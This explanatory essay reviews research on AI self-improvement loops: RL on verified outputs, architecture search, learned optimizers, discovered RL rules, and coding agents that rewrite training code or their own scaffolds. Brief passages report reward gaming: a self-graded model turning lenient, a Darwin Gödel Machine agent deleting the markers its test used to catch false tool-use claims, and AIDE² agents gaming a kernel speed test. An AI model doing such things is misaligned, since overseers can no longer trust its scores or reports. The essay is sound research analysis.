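Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion weights, on tests of mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models caught up and passed them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share solved within 256 attempts steadily fell.

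Lucky guesses could explain some of the base models' success, so the researchers read solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. In one set of grade-school problems, the base model produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 solved problems, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

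Yue and colleagues also found that the base models assigned high probability to the trained models' solutions. On a hard competition test, the base model could also solve almost every problem that a trained model solved. Six reinforcement-learning algorithms gave similar results, each leaving the trained model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. So even if the base model sets a ceiling, these algorithms had plenty of room to amplify its existing abilities. Distillation from a stronger model did expand the range of problems the model could solve, raising its whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

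Results from ProRL, a 2025 project that trained a model for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks, suggest the opposite. The project limited how far the model could drift from a reference copy and periodically reset that copy. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) reports that ProRL raised pass@k at every k and that the trained model solved problems the base model never solved. The trained model could also colour graphs larger than those it had practised on.

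The two results are compatible if training usually narrows the range of problems a model can solve but can sometimes widen it, given enough time and variety. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers one reason standard training gets stuck: when every attempt at a problem fails, there is no successful reasoning to reinforce, and these are the problems where the model most needs to learn something new. The paper argues that a suitable sequence of problems can overcome this.

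### Gains and losses on individual problems

Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable, so the average didn't show the gains. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training set, average pass@1 on two hard tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

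They attribute the losses to how training spends its effort. For a problem with success probability p, the benefit of raising p slightly is

d(pass@k)/dp = k(1 − p)^(k−1)

If a model has a 1/8 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, the chance that it fails all 256 attempts is almost zero. So if the model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, it can almost certainly already solve that problem with enough attempts. Further training on the problem makes the model's answer more reliable but also makes its answers less varied.

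When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult tests. The attempts contain no correct answers to imitate, so training makes the observed wrong answers less likely, which leaves more probability for other answers. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, a refined version of the method raised pass@1 from 7.4% to 9.9% and pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, with the pass@256 gain equal to three more problems out of 30. On the three larger tests, pass@256 changed by less than half a percentage point, so the method mostly prevented losses there.

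Yang asks whether the crossovers are real. Estimates of pass@k at different values of k reuse the same attempts, so separate error bars can't show that two curves cross. Yang's test requires the trained model to be clearly ahead at a small k and clearly behind at a larger one. Of nine public models tested with common limits on answer length, only one passed, and only narrowly. The other eight may still have crossovers, because a test with 1,000 problems can easily miss a small crossover.

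The length limit matters a lot because base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and their curves didn't cross. The curves did cross when the limit was 32,000 tokens. Yang then tested four trained models at the longer limit on 1,060 new competition problems. The gains and losses below are calculated from the reported rates at 128 attempts.

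| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion weights | +7.6 points | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion weights | +11.4 points | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason, 7 billion weights | +5.3 points | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion weights | +3.7 points | 21 | 22 |

Only the two smaller of the four models had statistically clear crossovers. ProRL's crossover weakens the claim that long training widens the range of problems a model can solve across tasks, but it doesn't contradict the graph-colouring result. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) argues that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k. AceReason's curve never fell below its base model's, but AceReason still failed on 14 problems that its base model solved.

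These losses don't mean that hard problems generally got harder. In one example, the base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On most of the lost problems, the trained models settled on a single wrong answer. Yang gave the ProRL model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, and it reached the right answer in only 17.2% of attempts. This fits the squaring example above, where a common mistake crowds out the right answer.

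Yang's controlled experiment allowed the most attempts, up to 4,096 per problem. Four models trained with GRPO fell behind their shared base model at around 200 attempts and ended up solving 10 to 17 fewer of the 3,000 problems, though only one of the four crossovers was statistically clear. The only model to finish ahead of the base model was another copy of it trained on worked solutions from an outside source, which solved 24 more problems. The GRPO runs lasted just 100 updates, so they don't show what ProRL's much longer training can do.

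### Strozzi's test without a teacher

Strozzi's experiment tests whether a loop can compound capability with an exact verifier and no stronger model to learn from. The tasks involve short programs that transform text, for example turning "Maria Lopez" into "M. Lopez". To create a task, the system runs a random program on several inputs. The model is given two of the resulting input–output pairs, but not the program, and must write a program that also works on the hidden pairs. Creating tasks and checking solutions takes almost no compute, but solving the tasks is hard.

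The solver was Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-weight model running on a single graphics card. In each round the model attempted new tasks, and the system kept only the model's own programs that passed every check, never the hidden originals. The next version trained only on the programs kept from that round. Strozzi measured progress on two sets of 200 tasks. The easy set had programs of up to three parts, and the hard set had programs of up to four, more than the starting model had practised on.

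Across four independent training runs, the share of easy tasks solved within eight attempts rose by an average of 7.2 percentage points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On the hard set, the gains were 5.1 and 2.8 points. The slowdown is less certain for the hard tasks, because in the run with published task counts, the number solved rose by eight in each round, from 76 to 84 to 92. Two rounds are too few to show where the gains would end.

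The comparison at 64 attempts is clearer. The table gives results for one run:

| Tasks | Model | Solved within 8 attempts | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% |
| Easy | After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | Before self-training | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| Hard | After two rounds | 46.0% | 52.5% |

At 64 attempts, the starting model overtook the trained one by 6 to 15 tasks in all four runs and on both sets. On easy tasks, raising the number of attempts from 8 to 64 added 22 points for the starting model but only 8.5 for the trained one. Strozzi concludes that the loop amplifies rather than compounds.

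Yang objects that Strozzi's error bars can't establish a crossover. The four runs make an accident of training unlikely, but they all used the same test tasks, so other tasks might give a different result. Strozzi also tested only one model and one kind of puzzle. An exact verifier reinforces only programs that the model has already found, and nothing in this loop encourages the model to explore. Within those limits, the result agrees with Yue and colleagues' findings, and it is easier to interpret because the loop has no teacher.

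Collecting more varied solutions did not prevent the narrowing. The average number of distinct correct programs per solved task rose from 2.79 to 4.05 between rounds, yet the model trained on them solved fewer tasks within 64 attempts. A varied training set is therefore not enough to show that a loop preserves the range of tasks a model can solve.

The experiment also shows a generation–verification gap, in which the model was much better at recognising a good program than at writing one. Several programs often fit the two visible examples but give different outputs on the hidden ones. Strozzi trained a second copy of the model, the critic, to choose among them. When the candidates' outputs differed, the critic picked a correct program 92.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for simple selection. But the critic learned this from the exact verifier's verdicts, and it could only choose from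 programs the solver had already written.

### EvoCoT's plateau

*EvoCoT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tries to make problems that the model fails on every attempt useful for training. The method first gives the model a problem and its correct answer, and asks it to write the reasoning between them. The reasoning is kept if the model can use it to reach the answer. Reinforcement learning then starts with the full reasoning as a hint and removes one step at a time from the end, until the model has to solve the problem alone.

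Suppose a solution has five steps. The model first sees all five and only has to state the answer. Next it sees four and must supply the last step, and so on. Each stage is only slightly harder than the one before, so some attempts are likely to succeed and earn a reward.

The method worked well on the training problems. A model with 1.5 billion weights, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, went from solving 55.7% of a large set of competition problems to 87.8%. The gains on six mathematics tests were smaller and didn't last:

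| Model | Before EvoCoT | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 63.6 | 64.3 | 66.7 | 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.2 | 52.2 | 53.5 | 52.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 19.5 | 20.2 | 20.4 | 19.3 |

Some of these changes may be noise, since a single problem on one of the tests moves the average by more than half a point. But all three models peaked in round two, and the weakest had gained little by then.

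Liu and colleagues trace the plateau to problems that the model can't explain even when given the answer. It sometimes rejected the answer and sometimes attached it to unrelated reasoning. About 10% of the problems that stayed unsolved had wrong reference answers, so more training could not have helped. The rest seem to need knowledge that the model never acquired. EvoCoT can widen the set of problems a model learns from, but only to those for which the model can produce reasoning that leads to the answer.

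### When a model grades itself

Without reference answers, a model can train on the most common of its own answers to each question, as R-Zero does. Under the sharpening formula, if that answer starts with a 40% share and each turn of the loop multiplies its odds by ten, its share rises to 87% after one turn and 98.5% after two, whether or not it is correct.

Training a model on its own majority answers can still improve accuracy for a while. Suppose a model's single attempts are right half the time, but its majority answer is right on 70 problems out of 100. Training on the majority answer can raise its accuracy from 50% toward 70%. After that, its attempts at each problem nearly all agree, even on the 30 it gets wrong, so the reward no longer separates good attempts from bad ones. This is consistent with the Qwen models mentioned earlier, which stopped gaining from their own majority answers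 by about round three.

Longer training can lead to the failure described earlier, where models gave the same answer to every question. This is reward gaming, in which a model learns to raise its reward without getting better at the intended task. When the same model both answers and judges, training can also make it a more lenient judge. Freezing the judge prevents this, but the model can still learn to make mistakes that the judge accepts.

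An incomplete outside check can also reward wrong answers. Strozzi's starting model found a program that fitted the visible examples within 64 attempts for 79.0% of easy tasks, but a correct one for only 68.0%. A loop that checked only the visible examples would have reinforced the wrong programs too. Even an accurate check can reward presentation as well as reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that accepting any clearly marked answer, instead of requiring it in a particular place, raised the base model's scores on every test. Part of the early gain from RLVR therefore comes from learning to present answers in the expected format.

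### What the 2026 proofs add

Most of the models in these experiments have fewer than ten billion weights, and frontier systems have achieved much more. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves open since 1991, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In November, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture in quantum computing theory. Its research system, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

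These proofs make it implausible that AI systems can only repeat solutions people have already found, but they don't show that training on verified output produced the new ability. These systems differ from the small models above in their base models, their training data and methods, the computing power they spend on each problem, and the software around the model. To isolate the loop's contribution, researchers would have to give the base model the same software and computing budget and see whether it could also find the proofs. It might, because a long search can combine many steps a model already performs well into a proof that no single attempt would reach.

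### The four questions

The model is trained on its own attempts and the result of checking each one. The improvement stays in the weights, but the same training can make the model stop finding some solutions it used to find.

The problems and the judgments of correctness come from outside the model, usually as reference answers, tests or an exact interpreter. The loop also needs a base model that succeeds at least occasionally. Methods that more clearly expand the range of problems a model can solve tend to use more outside help, such as worked solutions, a stronger teacher or rewards for individual steps.

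Gains per round usually shrink on a fixed set of problems. EvoCoT peaked after two rounds, Strozzi's average gains fell in the second round, and Chen and colleagues' model had nearly stopped improving on new problems after five passes. ProRL suggests that harder problems and longer training can extend progress, but none of these experiments shows a model improving by the same proportion each round with outside inputs held fixed.

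A better solver produces more correct solutions to learn from, so the ability being trained drives part of the loop. The solver can also begin to occasionally solve problems that were almost impossible for it before, and training on those problems then works much faster. But solving more problems doesn't make the verifier more accurate or add new problems to the set, and the solutions the model finds most often may crowd out the rare ones it needs for harder work.

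## AutoML and learned optimizers

In the loops described so far, people designed the networks and wrote the procedures that trained them. AutoML automates some of that work with a search program. If the program itself used networks, and it found better ways to build and train them, each discovery might speed up the next. Most AutoML systems never use their discoveries to improve the search, though a few experiments have come close to doing so.

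### A network that designs networks

Neural architecture search looks for good network designs, or architectures. The best-known early system comes from Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*. Each turn has four steps:

1. Propose. A small network called the controller writes out a design as a series of choices. For each layer it picks the size and number of filters (pattern detectors that slide across an image) and decides which earlier layers feed into it.
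2. Train. The program builds this network and trains it for 50 passes through 45,000 CIFAR-10 images.
3. Score. The network classifies 5,000 other images. The reward R is its accuracy cubed, which widens the gap between good and very good designs.
4. Update. The program adjusts the controller's weights in the direction

(R − b) · ∇ log P(design)

Here P(design) is the probability the controller gave the design, and b is a running average of recent results. If b is 0.80, a network with 95% accuracy gets a reward of 0.86, which makes its design more likely, while one with 90% accuracy gets 0.73, which makes its design less likely.

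The CIFAR-10 search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, reports that the search used 800 GPUs for two weeks, or about 11,000 GPU-days. The best design had an error rate of 4.47%. Zoph and Le then added 40 filters to each layer, which lowered the error to 3.65%, compared with 3.74% for a similar hand-designed network. Another hand-designed network reached 3.46% using a kind of layer the search did not include.

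A second search, on a small collection of English text, produced a new recurrent cell, the component that carries information from one word to the next. The cell lowered perplexity from the previous best of 66.0 to 62.4. It also slightly improved a translation system that was not used in the search.

The image network can classify trucks and cats but can't propose designs, so it returns only a score to the loop and never becomes the controller. The controller gets better at proposing designs during the run, but its own design stays the same, and it learns through Adam, a standard training algorithm that people wrote.

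The controller in the text search was itself built from recurrent cells, so Zoph and Le could have put the new cell into it and searched again, but they reported no such test. The gain would probably have been small, because nearly all the computation went into training the candidate networks. A better controller would save time only if it needed fewer candidates.

### How much the search contributes

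Zoph and Le found that their controller beat random search on the text task. Later studies found much smaller advantages for newer methods. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) defines two baselines that are easy to confuse. Random sampling draws one design and returns it, while random search draws many, tests them and keeps the best.

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li and Talwalkar, 2019) tested random search with a fair compute budget. Its version of random search dropped weak candidates early in training, so it could try more than 300 designs in two GPU-days. On the text task it reached a perplexity of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, a leading search method. On CIFAR-10 its error was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. DARTS, another leading method, did better than random search.

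A second version of random search, in which all candidates share one set of weights, scored 55.5 on the text task, where lower is better, against 55.7 for DARTS. When Li and Talwalkar repeated the search with different random seeds, it scored 56.5. The differences between methods were therefore smaller than the difference between two runs of the same method. A hand-designed network with an improved output layer beat them all, at 54.4.

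Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, used the weaker baseline, random sampling. They compared eight search methods with the average random design from each method's own search space, meaning the set of designs it can choose from. Across five image datasets, the searched networks did worse than the random ones in 13 of 40 comparisons. The study also measured how much other choices matter on CIFAR-10:

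| Change | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best search method instead of random sampling | 0.69 points |
| Deliberately poor building blocks instead of the usual ones | 0.18 points |
| A different random seed for the same design | 0.13 points on average, up to 0.39 |
| Full training recipe instead of the simplest one | Over 3 points |

When Yang and colleagues trained 214 random designs from the popular DARTS search space, all scored between 96.18% and 97.56%. People had already built most of the quality into the search space and training recipe, so searching could add little.

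The training recipe may matter less on harder problems. *NASTransfer* (2020) confirmed that it is important on small datasets but found that it made little difference in direct searches on ImageNet, where the choice of search method mattered more. Even so, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026) notes that random search often matches or surpasses more structured methods on a fixed budget, because performance usually depends on only a few of the settings.

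The compute needed for architecture search fell from thousands of GPU-days to one or two. People, not the networks found by earlier searches, invented the shortcuts behind this drop, such as weight sharing and early stopping.

### Searching for whole algorithms

AutoML-Zero, a 2020 Google project by Esteban Real and colleagues, gave the search much more freedom by letting it build whole learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate is a program with one part that sets up its memory, one that makes predictions and one that learns from examples. The search started with empty programs, made random changes, and kept the versions that learned best on small image tasks. It rediscovered simple neural networks and the standard method for training them.

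AutoML-Zero needs much less human knowledge in its search space than Zoph and Le's system, but its loop is no more closed. Its programs learn to classify images, and a better image classifier is no better at changing programs. The procedure that changes and selects the programs stays as its designers wrote it.

### Networks that train networks

An optimizer is a more promising thing to search for, because the search needs one too. An optimizer is the rule that turns measured errors into changes to a model's weights. The simplest is

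w_new = w − α · g

where w is the model's weights, g is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and α sets the size of the step. Adam, the usual hand-designed choice, also keeps running averages of past slopes. A learned optimizer replaces the formula with a small neural network U, which has weights θ of its own:

w_new = w − U(g; θ)

Training the optimizer means finding the θ that gives other models the lowest error at the end of their training. This takes a lot of computing because each test of θ requires training a model. *VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022), the largest such project, changed θ slightly in random directions, trained models to completion with each version, and moved θ toward the better results. It used about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (TPUs are Google's AI chips).

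On 83 small test tasks, VeLO always needed fewer training steps than Adam with a tuned learning rate, and on about half of them it needed less than a quarter as many. Its advantage in total computation was somewhat smaller, because each VeLO step takes more computation than an Adam step. VeLO was also unreliable in runs longer than 200,000 steps. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), an independent test on larger standard tasks, found that VeLO still needed tuning, did not consistently find better solutions than competing optimizers and was no faster.

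Learned optimizers now take much less compute to train. *Celo2* (2026) describes one that was trained in 4.5 GPU-hours, while VeLO took more than half a million times as many chip-hours. It beat well-tuned hand-designed baselines and worked on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, whereas VeLO had failed to generalise beyond 600 million. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) trained its optimizer on four small combinations of network and dataset, then applied it to language, image and graph models.

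People achieved the savings in *Celo2* by simplifying the design and using more varied training tasks. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) write that learned optimizers often still perform worse than hand-designed ones, partly because they are trained on short runs. Their remedy is to train them on longer runs with guidance from an expert optimizer.

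### Ten optimizers that train one another

The weights θ of a learned optimizer are only a list of numbers, so another learned optimizer can train them:

θ_new = θ − U(G; θ′)

G is the estimated slope of the optimizer's own error, and θ′ belongs to the optimizer doing the training. Researchers normally use Adam for this step. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam completely. Their loop works as follows:

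1. Start with ten learned optimizers that have random weights.
2. Assign each one a trainer, chosen at random from the same ten.
3. Let each optimizer practise on a wide range of tasks, such as training small image and language models, while its trainer adjusts its weights.
4. About every three hours, compare two random members of the group on 100 tasks. The winner's weights and its choice of trainer replace the loser's.
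5. Half the time, also switch to a different trainer at random. Then continue from step 3.

At first the optimizers either learned slowly or diverged, meaning their updates made performance worse and worse. After several days they matched Adam when Adam used the same step size for every task. Progress then sped up because better optimizers were also better at training optimizers. By the end of the ten-day run on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, they outperformed Adam even when its step size was tuned separately for each task. Metz and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop, and it is one, because the ability that improves also drives the improvement.

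The paper plots the acceleration but gives no rate for it and reports no plateau before the run ended, so we can't tell from it whether the loop compounds or only accelerates for a while. A toy model shows how growth can accelerate at first and then level off. Suppose v, the share of all possible improvement that an optimizer has achieved, grows at the rate v(1 − v). If v starts at 1%, it is 7% at time 2, 36% at time 4, 80% at time 6 and 97% at time 8. A run that ended at time 4 would show only acceleration. A limit is likely in practice, because the optimizer's network has a fixed size and no optimizer can train a model in fewer than zero steps.

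Some of the acceleration also comes from the poor starting point. A run that used Adam as the trainer would have skipped the slow first days. An experiment would show that the loop adds something only if self-trained optimizers became better trainers than Adam and kept improving from there.

### When the optimizer trains its successor

Two other experiments tested more directly how well a learned optimizer works as a trainer. In Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2020), *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute*, a finished learned optimizer trained new ones from random weights. It did about as well as Adam for 10,000 steps, and then its results got worse. Its own training had covered only runs of about that length. It also made no progress until the researchers added a hand-set limit on gradient size, taken from their Adam setup.

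The VeLO researchers repeated the test at full scale, using about 4,000 machines. VeLO had practised on a wide range of tasks, including the training of other learned optimizers. The results were mixed:

| What VeLO trained | Result |
|---|---|
| Small optimizers for a single task, three tests | Matched or beat Adam in two, diverged in one |
| A small optimizer for several image tasks | Matched tuned Adam |
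| A small version of VeLO | Unstable at first, and still behind tuned Adam with more data per step |
| An older learned optimizer at full scale | Kept improving over three days |
| VeLO itself at full scale | Improved early, then diverged |

Metz and colleagues concluded in 2022 that self-improving optimizers were "currently out of reach". Training a network as unusual as VeLO, their learned optimizer, was too different from the tasks VeLO had been trained on. The 2021 loop may have avoided this problem because its selection step could discard optimizers that diverged, and because its optimizers adapted to the task as they went.

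Metz and colleagues compare self-training to a compiler (a program that translates source code into machine code) compiling itself. The comparison also shows how a recursive process can stop improving. When an improved compiler first compiles its own source code, the new copy may run faster. If that copy compiles the same source code again, it produces an identical program. Further gains require someone to improve the source code. A learned optimizer can keep changing its weights for longer, but people still choose its design, its tasks and its measure of success.

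### Learning rules for reinforcement learning

DeepMind has applied a similar idea to reinforcement learning. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, an early paper in this work, describes a complete learning rule discovered by training agents in simple environments. The rule also worked to some extent on Atari video games, which were not among those environments.

Its successor, DiscoRL, is a network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions and outputs the action probabilities and predictions that the agent should move toward, as Gaspard (2026) explains in *GREMLIN*. An outer loop trains many agents with this network and adjusts the network so that the agents earn more reward.

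Disco57, the first version of DiscoRL, scored 13.86 on Atari, where random play scores 0 and a human scores 1, according to *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a set of notes on the research. It beat earlier hand-designed rules and also worked on unfamiliar games, including NetHack, a complex dungeon game. DiscoRL is a stronger result than most architecture searches because it improved a central part of the learning method and the improvement carried over to new problems.

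A second version, Disco103, did better still, but Disco57 did not discover it. The improvement came from a wider range of training environments. In *disco rl*, Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025) expect automated methods that scale with data and computing power to lead the design of such algorithms. On this evidence, progress depends on supplying more of both.

Work from November 2026 tests two of the remaining limits. Gaspard replaced the human-designed games with 16 randomly generated environments, each a small neural network. If this worked, the loop would no longer need people to supply games, but it remains unclear whether the method can produce a competitive rule. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) tests how Disco103 performs when an agent's teammate is also learning, so that the problem keeps changing. A rule that trained its own successor would also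 face an unfamiliar kind of problem, much as VeLO did.

Nobody appears to have shown that a discovered reinforcement learning rule can be used to find a better one. A convincing test would run the search twice with the same environments and computing budget, once with a hand-designed outer algorithm and once with the discovered rule. If the second search found a better rule than the first, researchers could repeat the test with that rule and see whether the gain persisted.

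### The four questions

Architecture search and AutoML-Zero score each candidate and use the scores to guide the next proposals. They keep the best design or program but do not use it to run the search. In optimizer self-training, the improved optimizer trains the next version.

People supply the search space, the tasks, the measure of success and the computing power. Architecture search also relies on a hand-designed training recipe, which often matters more than the search. Learned optimizers can be trained without a hand-designed optimizer, but this still requires a fixed procedure for estimating gradients and selecting the best candidates.

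If a new optimizer halves the cost of training, every later model can have the same saving, but the saving does not grow from one model to the next. For the gains to grow, the optimizer must also speed up the search for its successor, and that search must keep finding large improvements. If each search doubled the speed of the next, successive searches would take 1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 times as long as the first, which is the growth law with an exponent of 2. If the improvements instead shrank from a factor of 2 to 1.41 and then 1.19, each the square root of the one before, the total speed-up would never exceed a factor of 4. In the 2021 experiment, gains grew for part of one run, but no experiment has shown a series of optimizers or learning rules in which each discovers a better successor at a steady rate.

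Optimizer self-training has the closest match so far between the ability that improves and the ability that drives the loop. The match is still imperfect, because VeLO became good at training ordinary networks but not reliable at training itself. In architecture search, the two abilities are separate. DiscoRL's rules train agents within the search, but a different algorithm improves the rules. A more general system would need to change the search program as well as the networks it finds. Language models that write training code are an attempt to do this.

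## Language models that write training code

A learned optimizer can change only the part of training that its designers hand over to it. A language model that writes software can change anything people express as code, including the programs that train and run language models. The basic loop has four steps:

1. Edit. The model reads a program and the results of earlier attempts, then changes the program.
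2. Run. A computer runs the new version, which often means training a small model.
3. Score. A test measures the result, such as the running time or the error on unseen data.
4. Select. The system keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise discards it.

What the loop can achieve depends on which program the model edits. If it edits the training code of a small, separate model, the model doing the editing does not improve. If it edits its own scaffold (the prompts, tools and tests around it), the next round starts with a better agent built on the same weights. If it edits the code that trains its successor, the next round can start with better weights too.

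### Tuning a small model

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a minimal version of the loop. A coding agent edits one file, which contains a small language model and its training procedure. Each version trains for exactly five minutes on one GPU. A test measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, and the agent keeps the edit if the number falls. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, praises the fixed time limit, which allows a fair comparison between very different designs.

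According to Mentat's *autoresearch*, the agent made hundreds of edits in about two days and kept about twenty. Karpathy reported that the changes also worked on a larger model, and together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80. This check was important because the best of several hundred noisy results will include some that were lucky. But the small model can't edit code, and the agent that edits it stays the same. Autoresearch is therefore close to architecture search, with a far larger set of possible designs. Its five-minute training limit also favours changes that help early in training over those that help later.

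Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

This rise is across successive Claude models on the same task, so it doesn't show a single loop getting faster. Anthropic's staff, data and computing power all contributed to the better models. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and that the speedup doesn't translate into faster training of real models. The rise also looks smaller when measured by running time. The program takes 33% of its original time at 3x and 2% at 52x, so the earlier model had already removed two-thirds of the running time.

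Improving what a training algorithm learns is harder than making it run faster. In *AI4AI-Bench* (2026), coding agents get four hours on a GPU to improve the training algorithm in one of ten research projects. They succeed only sometimes, and the results depend heavily on how much reasoning the agent can do.

### Code that trains the next model

AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in May 2025, improved the Gemini models it runs on. It keeps a collection of programs, and the models propose changes to the promising ones. Automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become examples for later proposals.

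One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel used in training Gemini. A kernel is a low-level routine that performs arithmetic on a chip. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% speedup shortens the kernel's running time by about 19%, so the kernel must have taken up roughly 5% of training time. Even eliminating its running time entirely would have saved only that 5%.

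Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's proposals, so this is a real feedback loop, but a weak one. Cheaper training doesn't make the next Gemini better at programming unless Google spends the savings on more training or more experiments. DeepMind described the gains as moderate and said that each cycle took months.

Laboratories have since reported larger contributions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. The paper also notes that OpenAI's 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Because Luna is a smaller model and not a successor, this example doesn't show a stronger model being used for the next round of training.

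### Agents that rewrite their own scaffold

Training a large model takes months, but an agent can rewrite its scaffold in minutes. The Gödel machine, an old theoretical proposal, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are rarely practical, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (Jenny Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests its changes instead.

The system starts with one coding agent. In each round, it picks an agent from its archive, and that agent analyzes its own failures and edits its own code to create a new agent. If the new agent still works, the system tests it on programming tasks and adds it to the archive. Weak agents can stay in the archive because a poor design sometimes leads to a good one. The language model's weights never change.

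After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents' changes to themselves included better tools for viewing and editing files. When the researchers used the original agent to make all the edits, progress was slower, which is some evidence that better coding agents are also better at rewriting agents. But the starting agent was deliberately basic, so much of the improvement may have come from adding features that human engineers already knew were useful.

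The system also gamed one of its rewards. The researchers asked it to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the test used to detect false claims.

### AIDE² and the ignition test

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the startup Weco that uses two nested loops to improve an agent that does machine learning research. In the inner loop, the research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling problem. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. The system accepts a rewrite only if it improves the average score on data hidden from the research agent. Every version gets the same dollar budget, so a rewrite can't score higher just by using more computing power.

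In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, higher than the 0.749 scored by AIDE-human, a product Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The first two improvements came within six rewrites, and the other five took 79 more. In two other full runs, the system accepted only two and four rewrites.

The final agent matched or beat AIDE-human on four benchmarks that were not used to select it, including a weather-forecasting task unlike any in the original set. This is good evidence that the improvements were real. But on two of the four, including weather forecasting, the agent from rewrite 47 did better than the final agent, from rewrite 85. The later rewrites therefore brought no consistent gain outside the tasks used to select them.

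Some of the changes were clearly useful. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and put its whole history into every prompt. The final agent pursues several strategies at once and replaces the full history with a short summary, which made its prompts 7 to 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for experiments. A reduction this large is hard to repeat because the shortened prompts have little left to cut.

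Reward gaming also fell. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write faster GPU kernels, then checked whether the kernels also sped up the training of complete models. The share of cases in which an agent gamed the speed test fell from 55% for the original agent to 32% for the final one, compared with 39% for AIDE-human. There were only 38 cases, so the final agent gamed the test in just three fewer cases than AIDE-human. The researchers don't know which rewrites caused the drop. One change was an instruction reminding the model that hidden data would decide its score.

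The lower rate is encouraging, but a third of the cases still involved gaming. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* treats gaming as a central weakness of such loops.

AIDE-human made all the edits during the eight-day run. The research agent improved but never rewrote agents itself, so the run couldn't show that improvement was speeding up further improvement. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call an ignition test. They started from the agent produced by rewrite 47 and ran the outer loop for 50 steps, three times with that agent as the editor and three times with AIDE-human.

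The average final scores were 0.780 with the improved agent as editor and 0.782 with AIDE-human. The improved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for AIDE-human, but the researchers call the result inconclusive because each had only three runs. Even a clear advantage for the improved agent would have shown only one step of acceleration, which is not enough to establish compounding.

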